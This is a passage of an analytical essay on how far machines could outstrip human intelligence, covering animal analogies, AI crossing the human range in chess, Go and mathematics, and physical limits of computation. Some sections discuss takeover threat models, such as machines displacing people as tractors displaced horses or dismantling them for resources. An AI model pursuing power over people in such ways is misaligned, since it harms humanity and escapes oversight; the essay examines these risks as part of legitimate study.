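The most serious objection is that a machine might find something cheaper than people. The usual answer is what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or make ten chairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one chair. The machine is better at both jobs, but making a chair takes it as long as writing ten reports, so it gains if it can trade five reports for one of the person's chairs. The person also gains, because the chair takes an hour to make and the five reports would take five hours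 to write.

This calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the person alive. If the same land and energy could run a second machine, an owner who wanted only chairs would get ten an hour from them instead of one. Something similar happened to horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 but about three million by 1960. Horses could still follow commands and pull a plough as well as ever, but tractors did the work more cheaply.

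Unlike horses, however, which did not own their pasture, people own nearly everything that a machine would need. Whether a machine would have to buy those things or could take them depends on law and power as well as capability. Grace accepts that people would eventually become less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. The reply shows that the slogan about ants is a poor argument against trade, but the example of horses suggests that trade alone would not protect people well.

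### The case from chimpanzees

Writers often treat the chimpanzee comparison as evidence, not just as an illustration. The ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' and have broadly the same parts, yet people have visited the Moon, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends on human decisions. The argument is that if a modest change in brains could lead to all this, another could leave us in the chimpanzees' position.

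Yudkowsky uses the comparison in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring exceptional power. Yudkowsky replied that humans, Chollet included, are surrounded by powerful inventions that less intelligent animals could not begin to understand.

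In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky makes a more careful argument from the energy that brains use. A human brain takes about a fifth of the body's supply. If extra thinking had little value, mutations that let the brain do the same thinking with fewer neurons would have led to smaller brains. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky concedes that this shows very little about how much it was worth. He also thinks that size was the smaller part of the change, because evolution would probably have produced people much sooner if a scaled-up version of an ancestor's brain had been enough.

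But this is a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay, looks for others and finds no general rule that the cleverest animal in a region dominates the rest. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they do not control the lives of leopards, which sometimes kill them. The essay suggests that people crossed some dividing line that other animals have not. If so, a machine somewhat more intelligent than people would not dominate them unless it crossed another such line.

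The more intelligent side does not always win a conflict either. A reader of the essay gives the example of two drivers heading at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who visibly can't swerve will beat a more thoughtful opponent, because the opponent must then swerve to avoid a crash.

The timing also counts against the argument, since most of the gap opened long after human brains had reached roughly their present form. The writer David Chapman, whom another reader quotes, exaggerates when he claims that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. People had fire and spears very early and had reached Australia by sea some 50,000 years ago.

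### Vinding's answer

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the gap between people and chimpanzees came from two steps that can happen only once. People acquired symbolic language, which lets them describe things as remote as the history of life or the future of the Sun, and cumulative culture, which chimpanzees almost entirely lack. Vinding describes both as steps from zero to one, whereas a future mind could only extend abilities that people already have.

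Biology is one of his examples. Before Darwin and Wallace, nobody knew that natural selection shapes living things. Later biologists can refine the theory, but they can't be the first to discover it. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent mind could improve those predictions only slightly.

On this view, future minds would be less mysterious to us than we are to animals. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. People think abstractly and have sciences of minds and computers. The technologist Ramez Naam adds that we can already say useful things about a computer built around a star. For instance, physics would limit how much it could compute, and its parts would probably compete for resources.

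Hanson and Naam have a good case against the claim that people would understand nothing about such minds. But people could know the general limits on a mind without being able to follow its plans. A chess beginner knows that a bishop can move only diagonally but still has no idea why a grandmaster moved it.

Vinding also argues persuasively that language and cumulative culture explain much of the difference between people and chimpanzees, and that a larger brain in one isolated machine would not recreate that history. In a written debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts the chimpanzee argument for a similar reason. He argues that the human leap came partly from a sharp change in culture, and that nothing like it will happen when developers train an AI. But a model trained on human writing starts with much of that culture, so it does not have to repeat the leap. The chimpanzee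 argument could still hold if the machine used that culture much better than people do.

He is least convincing when he calls later gains "merely quantitative". People use roughly 30 times as much energy a year as they did in 1800, and most improvements in ships and guns since then have also been quantitative, but an army of 1800 would have no chance against a modern one. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if the important step was being able to pass on knowledge at all, it is odd that printing and the industrial revolution that followed seem to have changed human life more than writing did. Even if no wholly new kind of ability remains to be gained, quantitative gains could still make the gap between humans and machines very large.

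### Could copying or merging minds be another such step?

Vinding's argument also depends on there being no other steps from zero to one, but the ability to copy a mind looks like such a step by Vinding's own standard. People can teach a skill but can't duplicate a skilled person. A hospital that needs ten more surgeons has to wait many years while ten people train, and each of them will learn slightly different things. The owner of an AI model can make ten more copies in minutes, and each will have every skill of the original, including those that nobody could put into words.

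Yudkowsky sets out an imagined debate about how much difference such sharing would make. One side says that people may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can't pass on complete skills as a machine could. The other side says that the first 1 per cent may have been worth more than all the rest. A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to follow. Suppose each of *N* minds makes one discovery, and a fraction *c* of everyone else's discoveries reaches each mind. Each mind can then use

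1 + *c*(*N* − 1)

discoveries.

| Number of minds | Share nothing | Share 1% | Share everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | about 11 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | about 1 million | 100 million |

In the larger population, sharing the first 1 per cent multiplies what each mind knows by a million, and perfect sharing adds only a further factor of 100. This partly supports Vinding. A thousand minds that share everything would know far less than a hundred million that share 1 per cent, so a small group of machines would not pull ahead of humanity through better sharing alone. But a factor of 100 is still substantial, and machines could be numerous as well as good at sharing.

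The formula probably overstates what perfect sharing would add, because different minds often make the same discovery. It also leaves out how little one person can absorb. Someone who read a book a week for sixty years would finish about 3,100, a tiny part of a large library. Important results can therefore go unread. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored it until 1900. Machines that could directly add one another's memories to their own might avoid such delays.

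Merging AI models is much harder than copying them. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues gave several copies of a trained image-recognition model slightly different final training, then averaged the numbers inside them. The averaged model was more accurate than the best single version. Averaging usually fails with models trained separately from the start, because they store similar knowledge in different places. AI agents that work together today mostly communicate in text, much as people do, but faster.

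People can already copy AI systems, but this has not yet had an effect like that of language. Because identical copies share the original's mistakes, copying adds most when the original is already very good. It is still a plausible candidate for another great step, perhaps the best anyone has proposed. There might also be steps that nobody has thought of, just as no chimpanzee could have predicted what language would make possible. Vinding gives good reasons not to expect another leap like the human one, but he has not ruled one out.

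### People as plants

Comparisons with plants are mainly about speed. BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* quotes Lovelock's estimate that his cyborgs would think and act about 10,000 times faster than people, which he considers about the same as our lead over plants. His figure for plants is reasonable for some movements. A person can react to a flash of light in a fifth of a second, while a seedling may need an hour to bend noticeably towards a lamp, which is 18,000 times as long.

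Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* uses a much larger number, describing people as nearly stationary, plant-like objects to machines that run ten million times faster. One of Critch's readers traces the figure to the difference between a computer chip, which may go through a billion steps a second, and a neuron, which fires perhaps a hundred times a second. To illustrate this, Critch shows people a film of a railway platform in extreme slow motion, in which the waiting passengers barely move. He has tried the argument on about 30 people, showing the film to half of them, and says that those who saw it spent longer thinking of dangers themselves.

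A mind 10,000 times faster than ours would experience a ten-second sentence as lasting nearly 28 hours. At ten million times, the sentence would last more than three years. Such a mind could think through its possible replies before the speaker finished, so people might be unable to react before a fast machine had completed its plans. But this doesn't show that people could never understand those plans, because speed alone doesn't make a thought harder to follow. Lovelock switches his comparison from plants to dogs to convey how baffling the cyborgs' world would be.

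Plants are also a poor model of a slow person. A person who seems very slow to a machine can still state a wish, object to a plan or sign a contract, and an oak could do none of these things even if it were sped up 10,000 times. The relationship between humans and faster machines might be more like the one between the East India Company's directors in London and its officials in Calcutta in the eighteenth century. Letters took about six months each way, so the officials made many decisions before orders could reach them, but the directors could still understand their reports.

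Critch's readers also pointed out that faster thinking does not always mean faster action. A drone that flew 100 times as fast would have 10,000 times the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Machines would also have to wait for experiments, deliveries and human replies. Several readers doubted the factor of ten million for a whole mind, although one thought that a factor of 100 was plausible and would be enough for most of the argument. Critch prefers the speed comparison to those with ants or gorillas because he thinks it depends on fewer assumptions about how a machine would think, and he seems right about that.

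The plant comparison doesn't clearly predict how machines would treat people. Critch imagines machines taking people apart for fuel or carbon. In the Nautilus extract, Lovelock expects peace, at least at first, because the cyborgs would need living things to keep the Earth cool. He thinks they might exhibit live humans in collections, as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. Both writers assume the machines would be enormously faster than people, but they disagree because they assume different things about what the machines would want and need.

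| Comparison | What it supports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ants as masters | People might be unable to give a far more capable machine sensible instructions, even if it were loyal | The machine's options would lie as far outside human concepts as farms and spacecraft lie outside an ant's |
| Ants as trading partners | The stronger side may ignore or destroy those it can't bargain with | Machines could not talk to people, or would have no use for them |
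| Mice | Very large gaps between minds exist | There is as much room above people as there is between people and mice |
| Chimpanzees | A modest change in brains, together with culture, can change which species has control | Another change with comparable effects is possible |
| Plants | A fast mind could finish a plan before people could respond | Thinking takes up most of the time, and experiments, building and waiting take up little |

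## How far have machines already passed people?

Comparisons with animals treat people as a single point. Yudkowsky thinks the differences between people only seem large to us. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he draws intelligence as a long horizontal line. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein are all near the left end, the last two almost side by side, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein belong close together because they have the same brain parts, such as a hippocampus and a cerebellum, with perhaps some minor genetic differences. Chimpanzees have these parts too, so this argument doesn't show how far from people they belong. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said that Einstein should be way off on the right.

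The diagram suggests a prediction that researchers can check. The human range on a task is the distance between a weak human performer and the best one. If that range is short, machines should cross it soon after they enter it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates this with deliberately extreme dates in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. A machine that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

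### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research project that Grace helped to found, worked out how long machines took to cross the human range on several tasks.

| Task | Crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956 to 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game of strategy | 1998 to about 2019 | about 21 |
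| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) covers programs from one with an Elo rating of around 800, typical of a beginner, to Rybka. Rybka's rating of 2,902 exceeded the highest any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The early ratings come from a graph without sources, but an error of a few years would make little difference. Programs gained about 43 points a year while they crossed the human range and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, so they kept improving at a similar pace after they passed the best people.

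The end dates are sometimes debatable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses the year the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook took the title without showing that it was the better player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, chose 2017 because the program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May, and a version from October won 89 of 100 games against the May version.

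Recognising what photographs show is an exception, because machines passed people at it quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five untrained volunteers, given five guesses per picture, had a median score of 81 per cent. A program scored about 85 per cent in 2012, and another scored 95.5 per cent in 2015, just above the better of two trained people. But those two had trained on only a few hundred pictures, and nobody spends years practising this task. Machines might have taken much longer to pass someone with that much practice.

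Progress can be slow even in the last part of the human range. Programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. StarCraft, the subject of AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), was new in 1998, so nobody had decades of earlier research to build on. For many other tasks, the time needed to cross the human range is unknown because developers tested their programs only against experts, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

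### Why it took so long

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he considers several ways to reconcile the two. Grace's explanation is that people differ partly because everyone carries some harmful mutations. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that is little evidence of how hard the machine was to design. Alexander objects that mutations explain why people vary, but not why the variation is large compared with the distance between a mouse and a person.

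Another possibility is that games use little of the brain's power. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her expensive computer so that it runs only the building game Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one from Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations a second. A weak chess player might be using the brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master uses it more directly. Driving counts against this explanation, because it depends on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, yet driverless cars still spent years better than the worst human drivers but worse than the best. By 2025, about two decades after the first driverless cars finished a long desert race, Waymo's taxis were having far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

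A machine may also be superhuman at some parts of a task and very bad at others, so its average performance falls within the human range. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average falls there so often.

Alexander's last suggestion is that Hofstadter was right. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some scale for all animals, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Nearly four fifths of the distance from mouse to Einstein would then lie within the human range, and machines would need a long time to cross that range. Alexander worries that if evolution took people so far beyond chimpanzees in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

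Practice probably explains more than any of these. A chess champion has many thousands more hours of training than a beginner, while Yudkowsky's diagram compares brains. Go programs took decades to go from beginner to professional level, but only about six months to go from their first win over a professional to beating Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history. Machines' slow progress from novice to champion refutes the prediction that they will cover that range quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the gap between two people who have trained equally hard.

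### Is the human range wide?

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that human intelligence varies widely compared with the range of intelligence below the human level. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. Physical performance can also vary widely between bodies of nearly the same design. The best runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

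The psychologist David Wechsler reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He compared people near the top and bottom of every thousand on traits with a natural unit, such as running speed or memory span, and the ratio was usually no more than two or three to one. Both findings can be true, because an achievement such as publishing research needs several abilities at once. If it depends on five, and the best person is 2.5 times as good as the worst at each, the best could publish

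2.5^5 ≈ 98

times as much.

An experiment from the 1960s shows that the relative size of capability gaps depends on whether they are measured by subtraction or division. Monkeys needed about 1,470 attempts to learn to pick the odd one out from a set of objects, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. Children needed 710 fewer attempts than monkeys, and the best learners needed 622 fewer than children, so the two gaps are similar when measured by subtraction. The gap between children and the best learners is nearly three times as large as the gap between monkeys and children when measured by division.

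The range therefore has no single width. AI Impacts also concedes that variation among people is weak evidence of how fast AI will progress, since people would vary whether or not intelligence was hard to improve.

### Crossings since 2023

Recent crossings have been much faster. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed people and models on one scale, using technical and scientific tests. It estimated the dates of these crossings by fitting a straight line to the leading models' scores.

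| Human level | Position on the scale | Date models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Educated person from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Models went from the level of an average person to that of an expert in 29 months, while covering the whole range in chess took nearly half a century. The table also suggests that experts are only about halfway up the range, because they are as far below top performers as they are above the average person.

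The human positions are not very secure. The top performer's position is based on two scores, one from an international olympiad medallist on a set of school competition problems and one from the best player on a test called GeoBench. The educated person's score of 40 per cent on the competition problems came from one doctoral student. The tests also consist of closed questions with known answers. A reader objected that average people still have jobs, which would be strange if machines had overtaken them in 2022. The researchers replied that they had measured accuracy on the tests, not fitness for a job.

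It is less clear whether progress has sped up recently or has been fast throughout. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show faster progress than a straight line from 2023 would predict. Models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as the others. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports that almost all trends were straight lines. By those trends, models overtook good 13- and 14-year-old students in 2023 and 2024. But the study used no questions above a certain difficulty, so it could have missed an acceleration among the best models.

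The speed of progress is clearest in competition mathematics. A post quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* compares tests by how long the best people need for each problem. Models progressed from problems that take these people about six seconds to ones that take one minute, then ten minutes, and then about 100 minutes, at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's system reached the Olympiad's silver standard in 2024, and Google and OpenAI both reached gold in 2025. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that the best teenagers were still ahead that year.

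### The lead in chess

Carlsen was still the world's top-ranked player in December 2026, with a rating of 2,804 (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates version 18 of Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins the engine championships, at 3,829 on one list and 4,093 on another. Both lists are for variants of chess that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. Subtracting Carlsen's rating gives Stockfish a lead of 1,025 or 1,289 points. By the Elo formula, Carlsen should score one point in about 370 games with the smaller lead, and one in about 1,700 with the larger.

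Subtracting people's ratings from programs' ratings isn't really valid, because the programs on these lists play only one another, so no games link their ratings to people's. The same program's ratings differ by 264 points between the two lists, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. The best programs probably lead the best people by 1,000 points, give or take a few hundred.

Even so, the best program's lead over Carlsen is only about half of the 2,000 points between Carlsen and a beginner.

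Handicap games measure the lead without combining the human and computer rating pools. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top ten players, played four games against the program Komodo, which gave up a pawn or a comparable advantage each time. Nakamura drew three and lost one. These results suggest a lead worth about a pawn, which is usually enough to decide a game between grandmasters, though it sounds much smaller than 1,000 rating points.

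### How close are the engines to perfect play?

Computers have solved every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, but nobody knows what perfect play from the starting position looks like. The best indirect evidence is how often strong programs draw. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played against other engines. It won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705, or 62 per cent. The fifth-ranked engine in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* drew about two thirds of its games. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and these results fit that belief.

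If they are right, draws set a performance ceiling, the best result any mind could get, however intelligent. A perfect player that won one game in ten against Stockfish and drew the rest would score 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. Yet that player might understand every position completely, while Stockfish still made small mistakes that rarely lost it the game.

Testers bring out differences between chess engines by starting games from lopsided positions. The engines play each position twice, swapping sides, and the two games count as a pair. Stockfish (2026) announced that version 19 won more than three times as many pairs as it lost against version 18. But the gain in rating was at most 44 points, or an expected score of 56 per cent.

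Machines have already reached perfect play in draughts. In 2007 the Canadian computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that either side can force a draw, and worked out how. The world champion Marion Tinsley, who had lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years, was probably close to that level without a computer, so no mind could have played much better than he did. A program could still get better at beating weaker players, as AI Impacts notes, but it would have to choose the moves most likely to confuse them, and perfect play alone doesn't identify those.

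### Two or three stones in Go

Go has a better handicap system than chess, because the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts. In 1997 the best program won a prize by beating an 11-year-old who had given it 11 stones. By January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art could give Ke Jie two stones and win. In December 2019 Lee Sedol won one game and lost another against the Korean program HanDol after taking two stones in each.

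Programs have improved since then, so a top Go professional today probably needs a handicap of two or three stones. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one stone, and about 36 ranks separate a complete beginner from the strongest players. Measured in stones, the machine's lead over the best people is therefore less than a tenth of the human range. The lead looks much larger in games won, because a professional almost never beats a leading program without a handicap.

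Before Go programs were strong, a common guess among professionals was that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect player. If that guess was right, the best programs may have only about one stone left to gain.

Programs that far outplay people in ordinary games can still play terribly in rare positions, making mistakes that a club player would avoid. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that would have easily beaten any professional. Using a second program trained to search for weaknesses, researchers had found that the first failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a ring-shaped group of its stones. Pelrine learned to exploit this weakness and played without a computer's help.

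### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has no draws and no known ceiling, and in 2026 machines began to solve problems that nobody had been able to solve. The first results that year were more modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave AI models a week to answer ten research questions unlikely to be in their training data. The models solved over half, some with a lot of help from people. The mathematicians who set the questions already had the answers, so even a perfect score would only have matched what specialists had done. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June to grade a second round, in which four AI systems between them passed on seven of ten problems.

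The problems in the next table were different, because nobody had the answers.

| Problem | What it concerns | Posed | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | How many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | 1946 | Disproved, May |
| Jacobian conjecture | When a formula that moves points around can be undone by a similar formula | 1939 | Disproved for three or more dimensions, by July |
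| Local smoothing conjecture | How sharply waves can focus | 1991 | Proved, October |
| Riemann hypothesis | How evenly prime numbers are spread | 1859 | Proved, November |

People had worked on these problems for between 35 and 167 years. Even shortly beforehand, the change was hard to foresee. In July 2025, 16 months before an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that such a proof was obviously not clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that an olympiad problem takes a contestant about an hour and a half, while good research takes months or years, though he allowed that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome.

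The amount of human guidance varied. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. In December Google DeepMind announced that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. People posed all these problems and decided that they were worth solving.

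OpenAI's figures imply that there was no published progress on about 3,600 of the problems, or nine in ten. The company also withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Some of the most famous questions are still open, including P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The success rate was 9 per cent, but these were research problems, and no mathematician could seriously attempt 4,000 of them in a lifetime.

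Solving a problem first doesn't show how large the lead is. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole 34 days before Robert Scott, and we know the margin only because Scott kept going. Once a machine has proved a result, most people stop looking for a proof, so nobody finds out whether they would have needed another year or another century. The age of a problem is a poor measure of the lead, because a problem can stay open for 80 years with only a handful of people working on it seriously. In some cases people were clearly getting closer. The local smoothing proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had already settled the three-dimensional case in 2025.

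The machines' breadth also matters, because a model that tries thousands of problems will find the ones that happen to suit it, and those get reported. To measure the lead, we would have to give people and machines the same new problems and the same time, then count how many each solved. The 2026 results do establish that machines can now outdo the whole mathematical profession on some problems, which is a far higher standard than outdoing the best individual.

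### Where people are still ahead

The same models are much weaker at some tasks that ordinary people find easy. On abstract puzzles, the best models trail human experts and may trail the average person. Six of the ten runs in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* put them slightly above the average person, and the other four put them below. One of the tests behind this result involves predicting where a ball shown above some ramps will land, and three volunteers answered every question correctly.

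On long practical computer tasks, the best models had by late August 2026 only just reached the level of an educated person without special training. If recent trends continue, they will pass teams of experts by mid-2027, though the human levels are especially uncertain for these tasks.

The results on science questions are very different. On the GPQA Diamond questions, the best model scored 94.6 per cent and specialists scored 81.2 per cent. On a chemistry test, the best model scored 80.9 per cent and specialists scored 43.3 per cent. The researchers think these tests mostly reward remembering facts from across a field, which is much easier for a machine than for a person who specialises in one part of it.

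None of these tests involves a body. An ordinary adult can walk into a stranger's kitchen, find the cutlery, wash up and mop a spill without breaking anything. Robots are still far less dependable at such work, so in late 2026 the best AI system can outdo every mathematician on some problems and be worse than most teenagers at clearing a table. This is a gap in capability, though not necessarily in intelligence, because robots are also limited by their hands, sensors and batteries.

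## How far could a machine exceed a brain before physics stops it?

Tests of existing machines can't show how much better machines could become. Physics limits how fast switches can work and signals can travel, and it sets a minimum on the energy a calculation needs. Researchers compare those limits with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, to estimate how far a machine could exceed it.

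### Brains and computers, part by part

The switching speeds in the table are Bostrom's, quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The signal speeds come from Jacob Cannell's online essay *Brain Efficiency*, the chip's power from Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), and the memory figures from Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* (2025).

| | Human brain | Machine | Ratio |
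|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second | A processor ticks 2 billion times a second | Machine 10 million times faster |
| Signals | Up to 100 metres a second | About half the speed of light | Machine over a million times faster |
| Size | About 1.3 litres | A warehouse or more | No fixed ratio |
| Power | 20 watts | About 2,000 watts for one leading AI chip | Brain uses a hundredth |
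| Memory | 59 to 590 terabytes | Up to 0.288 terabytes on one AI chip | Brain holds 200 to 2,000 times as much |
| Working life | About 40 hours a week for 45 years | Up to 168 hours a week, with no fixed end | Machine works four times the hours |

None of these is a ratio of capability. Switching speed limits how fast a machine could think, but one switch does far less than one neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* allows for this by supposing that a machine needs a thousand transistor steps in a row to do the work of one spike, the electrical pulse a neuron sends. If a transistor switches a billion times a second and a fast neuron fires a hundred times, the machine is still faster by a factor of

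10^9 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster. The lower figure is well supported, because the calculation allows a generous thousand sequential steps for each neural spike. A speedup in the billions would require much faster switches than today's. The calculation assumes purpose-built circuits and leaves out the time a machine spends fetching information from memory.

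Cannell thinks memory is the real obstacle. One graphics chip of 2021 could do roughly as many operations per second as a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed for a brain-sized network. A thousand chips could hold the network, but they would run a thousand copies at human speed rather than one copy a thousand times faster, because reading the network from memory is slow and many copies can share each reading. Putting memory and processing in the same place, as the brain does, would remove this delay but make heat a problem. By Cannell's estimate, a device as compact and efficient as a brain would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. One reader replied that water flowing fast through fine pipes could carry away 400 megawatts, so heat may be more an engineering problem than a physical limit.

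Signal speed limits how large a machine can be and still work as one mind. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. A signal in a wire covers about 225 kilometres in that time, so a machine that thought at human speed could be the size of a small country. If it thought 10,000 times faster, it would have to fit within about 22 metres to keep signal delays as short relative to its thinking speed.

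Size limits how many parts a mind can have. A warehouse 100 metres square and 10 metres high has the volume of nearly 80 million human brains. But the elephant's 257 billion neurons, more than a human has, suggest that extra parts don't guarantee extra ability. A mind's working life limits its total hours of work. Companies usually replace their servers after five or six years, but a program can move to a new machine with everything it has learned.

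Either the brain or AI hardware can appear more energy-efficient, depending on the comparison. Sharma's figures imply that the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient per operation as AI hardware in everyday use. Olin-Ammentorp instead compares energy per word. A person talking at 200 words a minute on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word, and the 12 language models in the comparison generally used less, but only because each chip was answering many requests at once. A model serving a single user would use much more energy per word.

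### How much computation does a brain do?

Converting a computer's power into a number of human minds requires an estimate of the brain's own computation. Carlsmith (2020) made the most thorough estimate, in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, after consulting more than 30 experts. He counts floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers, such as a multiplication. He finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second are enough to do everything a brain can do. He thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are required at under 10 per cent. These estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

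He relies most on a count of signals between neurons. Multiplying the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often spikes reach them and by the operations needed to model each arrival gives

(10^14 to 10^15) × (0.1 to 1 per second) × (1 to 100) = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

His next method takes a part of the brain that computers can partly imitate and scales up to the whole. An image-recognition program needs about 10^9 operations per picture, or 10^10 a second to keep up with a person. If the brain uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of its capacity for the same job, and does it well enough to be worth 100 times as much computation, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Similar estimates from the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, range from 10^12 to 10^20. A third method compares traffic between neurons with traffic inside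 supercomputers and gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. The last uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.

The estimates differ so much because nobody knows which details of the brain matter to thinking. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, notes that a detailed model of the electric currents in a neuron needs about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simpler model that produces realistic spikes needs 13. The methods also estimate how much computation would be enough, rather than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many are sufficient, which leaves open whether fewer would do. Some tasks need very little computation. Sandberg points out that a computer sorts a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour.

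The power a computer would need to match the human brain depends heavily on how much computation the brain is assumed to do. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that such a computer would need over 10 terawatts, more than half of all the power humanity then used. At Sharma's figure for current AI hardware, 10^12 operations per joule, a computer matching Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation would need 1 kilowatt, ten billion times less. Better chips account for a factor of about 25,000 of that difference, and the rest comes from assuming that the brain does about 400,000 times less computation.

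*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith's full report, also warns that counting operations leaves out memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a brain-sized network whose connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes to store. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate them all at every step.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

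In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found the minimum energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases information. A bit is a physical object with two possible states, 0 and 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Under the laws of physics, two different states of a closed system can't merge into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must pass into the surroundings, where it becomes random motion, which is heat.

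The entropy of a system with *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit reduces *W* from 2 to 1, so the bit's entropy falls by *k* ln 2 and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At an absolute temperature *T*, this takes heat of at least *kT* ln 2. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is

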